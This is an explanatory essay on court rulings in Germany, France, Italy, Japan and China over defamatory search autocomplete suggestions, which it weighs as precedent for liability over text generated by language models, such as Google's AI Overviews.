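# Court rulings on search autocomplete defamation as precedent for liability over AI-generated text

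## How does autocomplete produce a phrase, and what must someone prove to sue over it?

In January 2011 a judge in Milan ordered Google to stop suggesting the words *truffa* (fraud) and *truffatore* (fraudster) when people typed the name of a businessman who ran finance courses. Google challenged the order and lost before a panel of judges that March, in Tribunale di Milano (2011).

Autocomplete is the search-engine feature that suggests ways to finish a query while the user is still typing. From about 2009, people and companies in Europe, Asia and Australia went to court because these suggestions put words such as "fraud", "rapist" or "triad" beside their names. AI Incident Database's *Incident 45*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, collects 28 reports from 2011 to 2018 on these suits and on related ones over search results. Judges had to decide whether a string of words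 that software assembled, and that no employee wrote, counts as a statement about somebody, and if so, whose statement it is. Large language models (LLMs), which write new text after training on large amounts of existing text, raise the same problem on a larger scale. How useful the old rulings are depends partly on how the two technologies differ and partly on what a claimant must prove.

### From a prefix to a phrase

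Most suggestions start from the query log, the search company's record of what people have searched for. When a user types a few characters (the prefix), the software finds logged queries that begin with them, and each further keystroke narrows the list. In Google's example, when a user who has typed "san f" adds an "e", San Francisco disappears from the list and San Fernando moves to the top.

The simplest way to order the matches is by how often people have typed them. Computer scientists call this MostPopularCompletion, and *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) treats it as a rough estimate of likelihood. A query's share of past searches stands in for the chance that the present user wants it. For a prefix p and a matching query q,

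P(q | p) = f(q) / Σ f(q′)

where f(q) is the number of times q occurs in the log and the sum runs over every logged query that begins with p.

Take an invented financial trainer, Tobin Marrask, whose name begins 1,000 searches a month, and a search box with room for four suggestions.

| Query | Month 1 | Month 2, if nobody clicks "fraud" | Month 2, if one in ten of the others clicks it |
|---|---|---|---|
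| tobin marrask trading course | 400 | 480 | 432 |
| tobin marrask fraud | 250 | 20 | 118 |
| tobin marrask reviews | 180 | 250 | 225 |
| tobin marrask free webinar | 120 | 170 | 153 |
| tobin marrask address | 50 | 80 | 72 |

In the first month "fraud" has a probability of 250/1,000, or 25%, and ranks second. If someone looking for the webinar types "tobin marrask fr", only two logged queries still match. "Fraud" accounts for 250 of their 370 searches, or 68%, so it moves to the top of the list. Something similar happened in Milan, where the businessman, whose courses dealt with trading, complained that *truffa* appeared to users who had typed his name and then "t" or "tr".

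A suggestion can stay in the box after interest in it has faded. By the second month, the rumour has died down, and only 20 people would type "fraud" unprompted, which would put the phrase fifth and out of the box. But the box still shows it from the month before. If one in ten of the other 980 users clicks on it out of curiosity, the log records 118 searches, "fraud" stays in fourth place, and the next month's users see it too. An operator can weaken this loop by discounting searches that began with a click on a suggestion. Designers of these systems do study how people react to suggestions. *Query Auto Completion for Math Formula Search* (2019), for example, lists skipped suggestions among the signals that a ranking can use. If the operator doesn't correct for the loop, the search counts partly reflect what the search company showed its users.

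Besides raw frequency, Google considers the user's language and location, so "driving test" brings up different suggestions in California and Ontario. It may also promote a query that is rising in popularity even if others are more common overall. *Seasonality Based Reranking of E-commerce Autocomplete Using Natural Language Queries* (2023) describes research methods that rank queries by their forecast popularity instead of past totals. A brief surge of searches about a rumor can therefore place a damaging suggestion about a person above queries that have been more common over several years.

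Not every suggestion repeats an earlier query. For long queries, Google's software may predict only the last portion, and Google says that it draws individual words and phrases from "word patterns found across the web" as well as from real searches. The method in *Neural Methods* joins what the user has typed to popular query endings, which can produce candidates that never occurred in the log. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) reports a trial that used the clickable text of web links instead of a query log. For queries of two words or more, the link text did better. Its best score was 0.443 against 0.366 for the log, on a scale where 1 means that the wanted query always comes first and a query in second place earns 0.5. In Milan, Google argued that the offending word pairs were simply the most popular searches, which fairly describes MostPopularCompletion but not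 these other methods.

Google applies its policy filters last. Its systems try to block suggestions that are violent, hateful, sexually explicit or disparaging, and its staff remove those that slip through, along with close variants. Since 2016 it has had a policy on names, which now rules out suggestions that link named individuals with "potentially disparaging or sensitive terms". Under that policy "tobin marrask fraud" should never appear, however many people type it. Many of the best-known lawsuits began before the policy existed. Google says its predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", but it concedes that people might take them that way.

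### How a language model arrives at a sentence

An LLM has no list of finished phrases to look up. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

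Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Tobin Marrask, and the model has so far written "Tobin Marrask is a financial trainer who was". It might give "born" a probability of 50% and "accused" 10% as the next word. Chatbots usually choose at random among the more likely tokens, so roughly one answer in ten would continue with "accused". After that, "of" is nearly certain, and "fraud" is a strong candidate because people in finance who are accused of something in the training text are often accused of fraud. If the model picks it, the result is a fabricated statement, a false claim that no source supports (often called a hallucination). This can happen even if nobody has ever written such a thing about Marrask or searched for it.

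*Personalized neural language models for real-world query auto completion* (2018) proposes language models for autocomplete partly because MostPopularCompletion, which ranks purely by frequency, "simply cannot predict a query it has never seen". Both techniques continue a piece of text with something probable. With frequency ranking, an engineer can trace an offending phrase to entries in a log and count them, but a language model calculates the phrase from what it learned across all its training data, so there is no single entry to trace it to.

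Search summaries add a search step before the model writes. Google's AI Overview is a summary, written by a language model, that appears above the search results. AI Mode, another part of Google Search, gives longer answers of the same kind. Google says both use "query fan-out", in which the model turns one question into several related searches, so a query about a weedy lawn also triggers a search for "best herbicides for lawns". They also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the ordinary ranking system fetches relevant pages and the model uses their contents to write an answer with links. The model is still predicting tokens, but the retrieved pages shift the probabilities, which makes a wholly invented statement less likely.

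AI-generated text can confuse one company with another. In LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court case, two publishing companies complained that AI Overviews had described them as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. They argued that the software had included material about unrelated firms. Link symbols beside passages in the overviews allowed readers to open the cited pages. Autocomplete had already raised the questions of whether readers do so and whether it should matter.

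The Munich judgment also shows autocomplete and AI overviews working together. The overviews answered searches that combined a name with *Betrugsmasche* (scam), and Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested the query to users who typed in the company name. The distinction between the two systems is narrowing further. Google's *A new era for AI Search*, from May 2026, announced a search box with "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete".

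### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation means communicating to a third person a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, divide defamation into elements but differ over who must prove each one.

A suit over a suggestion usually gets difficult when the plaintiff has to prove what the words mean. They must be words that would lower the person in the eyes of ordinary people, and "tobin marrask fraud" has no verb. It could mean that Marrask committed fraud, that he was the victim of one, or only that other people have searched for the two things together. Judges in Milan faced the same problem, although Italy is not a common-law country. They held that anyone who reads such a pair of words will immediately doubt the person's honesty. Both sides accepted that the pages behind the suggestion were harmless, but the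 judges gave this no weight because users have to follow the suggestion to find that out, and most have no reason to. Google argued that internet users know how to interpret what they see, but the judges thought this was true only of an experienced minority.

The words must also refer to the claimant. A full name is generally enough unless several people share it, because a suggestion has no surrounding text to show which of them it concerns. A summary, by contrast, may not clearly name the claimant. In Munich, Google objected that the overview never named one of the two companies and mentioned the other only in brackets.

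In defamation law, publication means that the words reached at least one person other than the claimant. Suggestions vary with place, time and the user's search history, so a screenshot from the claimant's laptop is weak evidence of what anyone else saw. Under the common law, everyone who took part in communicating the words may count as a publisher, but the defence of innocent dissemination protects those who neither knew of the defamatory matter nor were negligent in missing it. In the United States, a claimant may also have to overcome Section 230, the 1996 statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else.

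In Canada, as in most countries that follow English law, the defendant has to prove that the words are true, while American claimants usually have to prove them false. Whether an autocomplete suggestion is true depends on the meaning the court has already given it. "People search for Marrask and fraud" may be true even if "Marrask is a fraudster" is false. When a chatbot writes a complete sentence, the defendant has much less room to argue that it means something else.

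Common-law countries differ more sharply on fault. Traditionally, a publisher was liable for a defamatory falsehood even if it was an honest mistake. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court required public officials to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later decisions extended this requirement to other public figures. They also required private claimants to prove some fault, at least on matters of public concern. These tests depend on somebody's state of mind, but in the usual autocomplete case nobody at the company had seen the phrase before the complaint arrived. This is a large part of why so many of these disputes are about what the company did after it was told.

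Courts have often presumed harm once a claimant proves written defamation, but since 2013 England has required claimants to show serious harm to their reputation.

German law handles similar disputes through the personality right, which protects a person's dignity and reputation and which courts extend in part to companies. In the Munich case, the court based the claim on sections 823(1) (injury to protected rights) and 1004 (stopping an interference) of the Civil Code, read together with the constitution. A German court asks whether the statement interferes with the right, then weighs that interference against the defendant's freedom of expression and freedom to do business. The balance normally favors the plaintiff when a false statement of fact injures their reputation. The court must also decide whether the defendant is a direct interferer, who causes the infringement, or an indirect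 interferer, who contributes to someone else's and is liable only for breaching a duty to check. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied this law to autocomplete in 2013.

What a claimant must prove also depends on the remedy sought. German law awards damages, which compensate for past harm, only if the defendant acted intentionally or negligently. An injunction orders the defendant to stop. Because it concerns future conduct, a German claimant must show a risk of repetition but need not prove fault. To enforce its injunction, the Munich court threatened Google with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, or detention of its managers. The Milan businessman asked for removal and a daily penalty for delay. He got the order and €3,800 in costs, but no damages. The judges thought the case urgent because he advertised mainly online, the harm would grow as more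 people used the search engine, and its extent would be hard to prove later.

### What a ruling is worth as precedent

A precedent is a decision that later courts follow or at least have to consider. In common-law countries, a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it in the same hierarchy, so the High Court of Australia binds a trial judge in Melbourne but not one in Hong Kong or Atlanta. German and Italian courts are generally free to depart from a higher court's ruling in another case, but in practice they mostly follow the highest court because they know an appeal may end there. Even a binding ruling covers only the legal rule that decided the case, and a later judge can decline to apply it if the facts differ in a way that matters. In a case about AI-generated text, the obvious candidate for such a difference is that autocomplete ranks logged queries, while the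 AI composes new sentences.

A decision can persuade courts outside its own hierarchy but cannot bind them. The Milan court later changed its position on autocomplete, according to *Paoletti et all v. Google, 68306/12*, an entry in WILMap, Stanford's database of such cases. Judges in Milan cited foreign decisions when they ruled for Google, including one from the Swiss canton of Jura, according to *Google not liable for autocomplete and related searches results, Italian court rules*, a note by the Italian law firm Portolano.

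The 2011 order was easy to abandon because the judges issued it in urgent proceedings, where a court grants provisional protection without a full trial, although a Computerworld headline reproduced by the AI Incident Database read "Google guilty of defamation". The Munich judgment of 2026 has the same limitation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood in it ordinary and the theory of liability far from ordinary, but the judgment is an interim injunction from a regional court, with higher courts above it. Other well-known cases also carry less weight than their headlines suggest. Courts in Hong Kong and Australia ruled that a claimant could sue Google, which establishes that a claim is arguable, not that it will succeed. Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued over 43 suggestions, some containing "escort" and "prostitute", but Google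 deleted them and the parties settled in January 2015, so the case produced no ruling on liability.

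## What did Germany's highest civil court decide about autocomplete in 2013?

The German autocomplete case that did end in a ruling on liability was brought by a claimant much less famous than Bettina Wulff, identified in the published judgment only as R.S. He had founded a company that sold dietary supplements and cosmetics online through network marketing, and he chaired its board. In May 2010 he noticed that when people typed his full name into google.de, autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" or *Betrug* (fraud). Google had introduced the feature in April 2009. R.S. and the company sued and lost twice in Cologne, then went to the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH). The court ruled in their favor on 14 May 2013 in *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), case number VI ZR 269/12.

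The court held that the suggestions were Google's own content and that Google did not have to check them until somebody complained. German lawyers soon disagreed about whether the two holdings were consistent.

### Why the Cologne courts saw no statement

R.S. said that he had no connection with Scientology, that he had never committed fraud or been investigated for it, and that no search result linked him to either word. On 12 May 2010 he and the company obtained an interim injunction. Both suggestions disappeared after it reached Google's administrative contact in Germany on 27 May. But Google refused to accept the injunction as final, so the claimants began full proceedings. They asked for a permanent injunction and their pre-trial legal costs, and R.S. also asked for compensation.

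The Cologne Regional Court dismissed the claim in October 2011. Rechtsanwalt Möbius' *Google Rechtsprechung*, a law firm's survey of German cases about Google, quotes the court's reasoning. The court thought a sensible user knows that a technical process generates the suggestions and that nobody has assessed whether they make sense. Because people use the same keywords in many contexts, the court considered a name followed by another word to be only a combination of search terms until someone looks at the results.

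In May 2012 the Cologne appeal court (Oberlandesgericht Köln) agreed. It doubted that the word pairs had any definite meaning but left the question open. At most, it said, an average user would learn from them that earlier users had searched for the words together, or that the words appeared somewhere in the linked pages. This was true, so the claimants had to tolerate it. They had submitted a survey of how the public understood the suggestions and wanted the court to commission an expert study as well. The judges declined because they considered themselves part of that public.

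### What a name and a word convey together

The BGH found that the appeal court had not considered what users expect from the suggestions. In the BGH's view, a person searching for information expects a suggestion to have something to do with the name, or at least thinks this possible. The judges inferred this from the product's design. Google wants to attract as many users as it can because its commercial customers pay to reach them. It therefore builds the feature to offer suggestions that will help people with their search. It ranks word combinations by how often others have typed them, on the theory that the popular ones will be useful because they reflect real connections.

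The judges concluded that the two suggestions conveyed a factual link (*sachlicher Zusammenhang*) between R.S. and the words "Scientology" and *Betrug* (fraud). They found both words specific enough to do so. Press coverage had given the public definite ideas about Scientology. Readers would understand *Betrug* to mean at least that somebody had taken advantage of somebody else in a morally blameworthy way, even if they did not have the criminal offence in mind.

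Neither court relied on survey evidence about the average user. The BGH's argument from autocomplete's design is the better one, but it relies on the assumption that popular searches reflect real connections. They may reflect very little if the count includes people who clicked on an earlier suggestion out of curiosity. This doesn't undermine the court's reading, because the test under German law is how a reasonable audience would understand the words, and that audience cannot see what produced the count.

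The judges then weighed R.S.'s personality right against Google's freedom of expression and freedom to do business. They acknowledged that users benefit from the feature and that R.S. did not object to people finding him through the search engine. They decided in his favor because they treated the link as false, and nobody has to tolerate false statements of fact. The lower courts had made no findings on whether the link was false, so the BGH had to accept the claimants' assertion that it was for the purposes of the appeal.

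German courts had jurisdiction even though Google was located in the United States. The harm would occur in Germany, where R.S. lived and the plaintiff company had its seat, and Google had taken part in the case without contesting jurisdiction.

### Own content, but no duty to check until someone complains

At the time, section 7 of the German Telemedia Act made providers responsible under the general law for their own information, while sections 8 to 10 limited their responsibility for information they merely transmitted, cached or stored for others. Section 10, the hosting privilege, protected services that stored other people's material without knowing it was unlawful.

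The BGH applied section 7 to autocomplete because Google's program had evaluated what users typed, formed the word combinations and offered them to the next user. Google was not displaying a page on which a third party had joined "R.S." to *Betrug*. Austria's Supreme Court took the same view in OGH (2016), reasoning that a search engine operator is responsible for an algorithm it developed itself.

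An injunction does not depend on fault, and the BGH added that a defendant's ignorance of the facts is no defence either. Even so, the court considered what exactly Google had done wrong, rather than treating it as automatically liable from the moment the suggestions appeared.

Google did nothing wrong by writing and running the software. The constitution protects this as a business activity, and Google had not designed the program to spread falsehoods about anyone. A damaging combination could arise only if users behaved in a certain way. The judges could therefore blame Google only for failing to take enough precautions against suggestions that infringed other people's rights. The law imposes liability for such an omission only if the defendant could have prevented the harm and could reasonably be expected to do so.

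Google could have prevented the harm, since it controlled the program, but the court doubted that it could reasonably be expected to examine every suggestion in advance. Such a requirement would make it impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, to run a search engine with a fast suggestion feature. The judges accepted that filters might be necessary and workable in some areas, such as child pornography, but thought that no filter could anticipate every injury to someone's reputation. The operator therefore has a duty to check only once it learns of the infringement, and must then also prevent such infringements in future.

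The court took this standard from its October 2011 ruling on a post that a third party had published on Google's blogging service. According to Rechtsanwalt Möbius, a host has to act under that ruling only if the complaint is specific enough to show a violation without a detailed investigation. The host then forwards the complaint to the blogger and deletes the post if no answer comes within a reasonable time. If the blogger disputes the complaint, the host asks the complainant for more information. An autocomplete suggestion has no blogger who could defend it, so the operator hears only from the complainant.

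### Do the two halves fit together?

The judgment appears in the BGH's official reports, and IPRspr's index entry for it, *BGH, Urt. vom 14.05.2013* (2013), lists four journals that printed it with an annotation. Two German lawyers, Adrian Schneider and Niko Härting, objected within weeks that the court had contradicted itself, because someone who publishes their own content is normally a direct interferer, while the duty to check exists for indirect interferers. Härting asked in his title who was still supposed to understand the reasoning. The same awkwardness appears in WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12* (2013), which describes Google as "a creator of content" but locates the danger to personality rights in its users' behavior.

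The contradiction is less severe than it looks, because the court was answering two different questions. It asked who made the combination, which determines whether the statutory privileges apply, and whether the maker breached a duty, which depends on what it could reasonably have done. A manufacturer may be responsible for its own product and still not be at fault for a defect it had no practical way to find. The reasoning is still odd, because German law doesn't usually consider fault when a claimant wants only an injunction. The BGH made fault relevant by describing Google's conduct as an omission. A newspaper that prints a false story could also say that it merely omitted to check it, but no German court would let it wait for a complaint before acting. The difference must lie in the facts the court relied on, which were that users supply the combinations and that there are far too many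 for anyone to review.

The finding that the suggestions were Google's own content made little difference to R.S.'s injunction. The BGH had already said in the blog case that section 10 covers only criminal liability and damages, so the privilege would not have protected Google from an injunction anyway, and a host also has to act once it receives notice. The finding matters more for later technology. A statutory protection applies to every service that fits the definition, but after this judgment Google's protection depended on what the judges thought could reasonably be expected of an autocomplete operator. A court considering a different technology can take a different view, as the Munich court did in 2026 when it distinguished the ruling in its decision on AI Overviews.

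### The trouble with a "factual link"

Another criticism concerns the meaning the court gave to the suggestions. In Der Grüne Bote (2013), a German journal of competition and intellectual property law, Christian Gomille called the factual link an unsuitable test because it is almost always possible to find one. A man has a link to Scientology whether he belongs to it, campaigns against it or does business with its members, and he has a link to fraud whether a court convicted or acquitted him. Taken literally, the suggestion would be false only if he had no connection to the subject at all.

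R.S. himself may not have met that test. Gomille cites another law professor, Thomas Hoeren, who observed in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that R.S. had criticised Scientology online. If so, there was a factual link, though hardly the one most people would infer. Gomille suspects that anyone who still finds such a suggestion unlawful is talking about a factual link but tacitly reading a full sentence into it, such as "R.S. is a Scientologist". In Gomille's view, the law does not permit this. Courts do find hidden assertions, but only where the reader cannot avoid the conclusion. These are typically cases where a person has chosen to be vague to escape liability, and an algorithm does not make that choice.

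The supposedly neutral test also fails with words that express only a judgment. If autocomplete adds "repulsive" to a name, the only conceivable link is that the person is repulsive, so under the test, the suggestion counts as a statement about them.

Gomille treated autocomplete suggestions as questions, which can be unlawful. People who search for a name together with "fraud" are asking a question in shortened form, and autocomplete helps the next user ask it too. German constitutional law protects questions as strongly as opinions, but it recognizes that they contain assumptions. A question becomes unlawful if its assumption is false and the person asking had no basis for it. In Gomille's view, the search engine always has a basis at first, because its query log shows that people really are asking the question. It loses that basis when the person concerned proves to the operator that the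 assumption is false. The complaint would have to identify the assumption behind the words and explain why it is untrue. Gomille thought that this would seldom succeed, though it might for Bettina Wulff, because press coverage had made the rumor about her so specific.

This theory also makes liability depend on notice, but without relying on omissions. Its weakness is that the person harmed must work out what thousands of strangers were thinking. The BGH's test is easier for claimants to meet but vaguer. Suppose Tobin Marrask, the invented trainer, had once lost money to a swindler. The suggestion "Tobin marrask fraud" would then reflect a real connection but still leave most readers with a false belief about him. The lawyer Thomas Stadler raised the same difficulty in 2013, along with the case of someone whom prosecutors are already investigating. The judgment resolves neither case, because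 the BGH had assumed that R.S. had no connection with fraud.

### The incentive to delete

The law professor Georgios Gounalakis defended the outcome as a reasonable balance. People can have false suggestions about themselves removed, Google can keep offering the feature without reviewing each phrase, and users keep a convenient tool. But Gounalakis also doubted that a search company is well placed to judge complaints, and thought it would be tempted to delete whatever anyone objects to. Keeping a suggestion exposes the company to a lawsuit, while deleting one carries almost no risk. Users may therefore lose a justified warning about a dishonest trader without ever knowing it existed.

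Google seems to have become more accommodating. Shortly after the ruling, Arno Lampmann's law firm in Cologne wrote to the company on behalf of several clients. Before the end of May, Lampmann (2013) reported in *Google deletes terms from the autocomplete function* that Google had removed the suggestions. A firm that represents complainants has a reason to publicise its successes, so his report is evidence that Google complied in some cases, but it is little help in judging how often Google did so or whether the complaints were justified.

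The harm from excessive deletion depends on what is deleted. Readers lose a blog post if its host deletes it after an unfounded complaint, but if Google deletes a suggestion, the pages about the trader remain in the search results, and anyone who already has a suspicion can type the second word themselves. The BGH did not make this argument, which is specific to autocomplete, but it is probably the best reason to tolerate some excessive deletion there.

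### What Google had to stop in the end

Jordans (2013), in *German court orders changes to Google search hints*, correctly reported the rule that Google must respect requests to remove defamatory entries. Despite the headline, the BGH had not yet ordered Google to change anything. It set aside the appeal court's judgment and sent the case back to Cologne, where the judges had to decide whether Google had breached its duty to check and whether it owed R.S. any money.

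The Cologne appeal court ruled on the remanded case on 8 April 2014 (case 15 U 199/11). After a remand, a German court must follow the legal view on which the higher court based its reversal. Two years earlier, the Cologne judges had found that the suggestions made no statement. According to Rechtsanwalt Möbius, they now pointed out repeatedly that they were bound by the higher court's view. They treated the link to Scientology as false and considered what Google had done about it.

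The court decided differently on the two words. According to Raab's *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries* (2014), R.S. emailed Google on 4 May 2010 asking it to delete "Scientology". Google replied on 13 May that the entries arose automatically and that it could not meet individual requests to remove or change them. The claimants had obtained an interim injunction the day before, but it had not yet reached Google's German contact. The judges found that Google had breached its duty by refusing to act when it knew of the infringement, and that this breach created the risk of repetition that a German claimant must show. They ordered Google to stop suggesting "Scientology" after R.S.'s name.

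The judges rejected the part of the claim about *Betrug* ("fraud"). Google had removed that suggestion quickly, as the law required, so it had committed no breach that it might repeat. Fraud was arguably the more damaging of the two suggestions for a businessman, but the outcome depended on how Google had responded to the complaint. A claimant can therefore get a false suggestion removed and still lose in court, and may have to pay legal costs.

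R.S. received no compensation. The BGH had already noted that German courts award money for violations of personality rights only within narrow limits, and the Cologne judges did not think Google was seriously at fault. They also refused leave to appeal.

The duty to prevent future infringements required more than a single deletion. In November 2014 the Cologne Regional Court granted another entrepreneur an interim injunction. According to the entrepreneur's law firm, LHR, Google had responded to the complaint, but the unwanted suggestions came back if a user typed the name and then the letter "b". Autocomplete generates a new list with every keystroke, so removing a phrase from one list does not necessarily remove it from the next. The court held that this incomplete removal also violated the entrepreneur's rights.

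Complainants did not always win. *OLG Frankfurt* (2023), a note in the journal *Computer und Recht*, reports that Frankfurt's appeal court refused an injunction against Google over autocomplete.

### Bettina Wulff

Wulff's lawyer, Gernot Lehr, had filed suit in Hamburg in September 2012, eight months before the BGH ruled. According to Lichtenberg's *Wulff vs. Google* (2012), the suit aimed to stop autocomplete from combining Wulff's name with salacious keywords. The suggestions echoed a rumor that Wulff had once worked as an escort. iTnews' *Google sued in Germany over defamatory search results* reports that Google had refused to remove them, saying they were simply the result of an algorithm. It had given R.S. a similar answer in 2010. *Der Spiegel* accused Google of double standards, saying it blocked search terms when powerful companies lobbied for this or its own requirements called for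 it. If that is right, the difficulty of intervening in individual cases was partly a matter of policy.

Wulff argued that the suggestions gave the rumor further support, according to Website Boosting's *Rufmord 2.0* (2012). People clicking on them out of curiosity could also have kept the phrases popular. The lawsuit may have spread the rumor further, since many people probably first learned of the suggestions from reports about the case.

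The BGH's decision in R.S.'s case left Google in a weak position in Hamburg before the January 2015 settlement. Google could no longer argue that an automatic suggestion conveys nothing. It had also rejected Wulff's complaints, and it later lost the "Scientology" half of the Cologne case for the same kind of conduct.

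## Why did courts in France, Italy, Japan and China disagree?

On 19 June 2013, five weeks after the BGH ruled for R.S., France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, decided a very similar dispute in Google's favor. Judges in Italy and China had already disagreed among themselves, in Milan even within the same court. The search companies made largely the same argument everywhere, that their software had assembled the words from users' searches and nobody at the company meant anything by them.

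| Court and year | Words beside the name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2010 | "rape", "rapist" | Order to remove them |
| Paris (appeal), 2011 | *escroc* (crook) | Order to remove it, €1 in damages |
| Cour de cassation, 2013 | *escroc*, same case | Win for Google, new hearing in Versailles |
| Milan, 2011 | *truffa*, *truffatore* | Order to remove them |
| Pinerolo, 2012 | "arrested", "under investigation" | Win for Google |
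| Milan, 2013 | *setta* (sect), *plagio* (brainwashing) | Win for Google |
| Tokyo, 2013 | Words linking a man to crimes | Order to change autocomplete, 300,000 yen in damages |
| Beijing (appeal), 2009 | "swindler" | Win for Baidu |
| Beijing (appeal), 2015 | Name of a former employer | Win for Baidu |

### France: an insult without an author

The French cases arose under the Press Law of 1881, which covers both defamation and public insult. The law defines defamation as the allegation of a specific fact and insult as an abusive expression that alleges none. It presumes that whoever publishes an insult means harm.

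Google lost an early case in Paris in September 2010. It involved a man who was appealing a conviction for corruption of a minor and whose name brought up the suggestions "rape" and "rapist". Gizmodo reported that the court told Google to remove the suggestions and prevent similar pairings in future. A Google spokesperson replied that other users had typed all these queries before. The judges would not treat Google as an intermediary because it could change its suggestions, according to MediaLaws' *A New Italian Decision on Google Suggest and Defamation*.

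Lyonnaise de Garantie, a company in Lyon, complained to Google France on 28 October 2010 about the suggestion "lyonnaise de garantie escroc". Google answered that the system was automatic. On 7 December a bailiff found that the phrase still appeared on six of Google's national sites, as the last of three suggestions. The company sued for public insult and asked for €50,000. French press law places responsibility on a publishing director, who is a person, so the company also sued Eric S., Google's legal representative at the time.

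The company won at first instance, and the Paris appeal court upheld the result in *Eric S., Google c./ Lyonnaise de garantie* (2011). Google argued that no human thought lay behind the phrase. The judges replied that Google's business was to circulate human thoughts and that an algorithm was only its way of organizing and presenting them. Google already kept pornographic, violent and hateful queries out of the suggestions, which showed that people could intervene, and it had known about this suggestion since October. The search results did not justify the word either. They included a dispute involving a different company and some anonymous attacks that offered no evidence.

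The Cour de cassation overturned this in 2013 (case number 12-17.591), describing the feature as purely automatic in its operation and random (*aléatoire*) in its results. It concluded that Google therefore could not have intended to say the displayed words, or to give them a meaning beyond their appearance side by side as a search aid.

That wording comes almost verbatim from Google's appeal, where it supported a fallback argument that the company had acted in good faith. The court went further and used it to hold that there was no insult. A company that ignores a complaint will find it hard to prove good faith, but the complaint makes no difference if automation means that nobody has said anything. The court's reasons do not mention the October complaint.

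"Random" is also an odd description, because Google's lawyers had told the court that the software picks the most frequent queries. The judges probably meant that nobody at Google could foresee a particular result. That is fair for the first time the phrase appeared, but by December 2010 Google knew what typing "lyonnaise de g" would produce.

The court's criminal chamber used similar reasoning in January 2017. An estate agency had found *arnaque* (scam) beside its name in December 2009. The word had disappeared by late February 2010 but returned in March, this time among Google's "related searches". French press offences expire after three months, so the agency's complaint that June was in time only if the reappearance counted as a new publication. The court held that it did not, because an automatic process had recombined the words without Google intending to repeat them. According to CMS's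 *Prescription des infractions de presse sur Internet*, the decision confirmed the 2013 principle. Strictly, the 2017 decision settled only when the three-month period starts, but it still leaves claimants in a poor position because suggestions come and go with search traffic. In the Cologne case of November 2014, by contrast, the return of a suggestion counted against Google.

### Italy: one court, two answers

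In 2011 the Tribunale di Milano was willing to call Google a hosting provider but thought this was irrelevant. The businessman was complaining about a pairing of words, not a stored page, and Google had designed and chosen to run the system that produced it. The court described such software as neutral only in the abstract, since it stops being neutral when it produces an improper combination. Google had adopted the system for a commercial purpose, to attract more searches by making its search engine easier to use, and was liable for the results under article 2043 of the Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful harm. The judges thought it did not matter that Google had intended no harm or that the words came partly from an article the businessman had written himself.

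A court in Pinerolo, near Turin, disagreed in April 2012. An entrepreneur who had never been arrested found "arrested" and "under investigation" among the suggestions for his name, and Google refused his request to remove them. As MediaLaws reports, the judge held that the words showed only that some users had recently wanted to know whether he was under investigation or arrest. A suggestion was therefore closer to a question than to a statement. The judge added that defamation required malice and that Google was a hosting provider.

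In March 2013 the Milan court switched to this view. Two non-profit associations and their president had complained about several suggestions. Google removed "crook" and "scam" but left *setta* and *plagio*, according to *Is Google liable for Autocomplete results?* (2013). Judge Angela Bernardini refused an injunction. She classed Google as a caching provider, a service that stores information temporarily to pass it on more efficiently, and found that Google did not structure, organize or influence the suggestions.

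Classifying Google as a caching provider did not settle the case, because a caching provider escapes liability only until a court or authority orders it to remove something, and the associations were asking a court for such an order. According to Portolano, they failed because the judge found no defamatory statement that could justify one. The judge reasoned that the suggestions did not represent what Google thinks and that the average user knows an algorithm produces them. Two years earlier, the same court had thought that only an experienced minority of users could interpret them correctly. Neither account suggests that the court relied on a survey of users.

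Both descriptions of the user could be right. People may know that software produced the word "fraud" and still suspect that it has some basis, because knowing how the suggestion came about doesn't tell them whether it is true.

### Japan and China

In the Japanese case, autocomplete linked a man's name to crimes he said he had nothing to do with. Press reports in the AI Incident Database describe a 2012 order to disable part of autocomplete after complaints that it violated privacy. In 2013 a court ordered Google to stop suggesting the link and to pay the man 300,000 yen, then about $3,100. The sum is small, but R.S. and the Milan businessman received no damages. A trial court made the award, which was open to appeal, so it is weak evidence of what Japanese law is.

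China's best-known case is Ren Jiayu's suit against Baidu, the country's main search engine. In February 2015 Ren searched for his own name and found that Baidu's "related searches" combined it with Wuxi Taoshi, the name of a company he had once worked for. He said the company had a bad reputation and the association made it hard for him to find a job, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Have No Right to Be Forgotten, Court Rules*. Unlike autocomplete suggestions, related searches appear on the results page after the user has finished typing, but both draw on the same kind of data. Baidu said its suggestions for Ren were based on about nine months of searches and six algorithms.

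Ren lost twice, the second time on 25 December 2015. According to *Right to be forgotten denied in the Chinese court* (Low, 2016), he lost mainly because the words were factual and not defamatory, and because users' searches had generated them without Baidu creating or controlling them. Ren also claimed a "right to be forgotten", the European right to have search engines drop outdated or irrelevant results about a person. The judges said Chinese law recognized no such right. They still considered whether he had a legitimate interest that deserved protection, and decided he did not because he still worked in business education. Techdirt's *China Gets Its First 'Right To Be Forgotten' Lawsuit* reproduces a translated passage in which the court called his background important to the customers and students he hoped to attract.

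Ren had worked with the company, so the court could have dismissed his defamation claim on that ground alone. An earlier Beijing case is a better test of Baidu's argument. Jinde, a pipe manufacturer, found "Jinde swindler" and similar phrases among the related searches for its name. Its lawyers wrote to Baidu, which did not remove the phrases. The trial court held Baidu liable. The court said Baidu did not have to examine everything in advance but had to delete plainly defamatory material once it knew about it.

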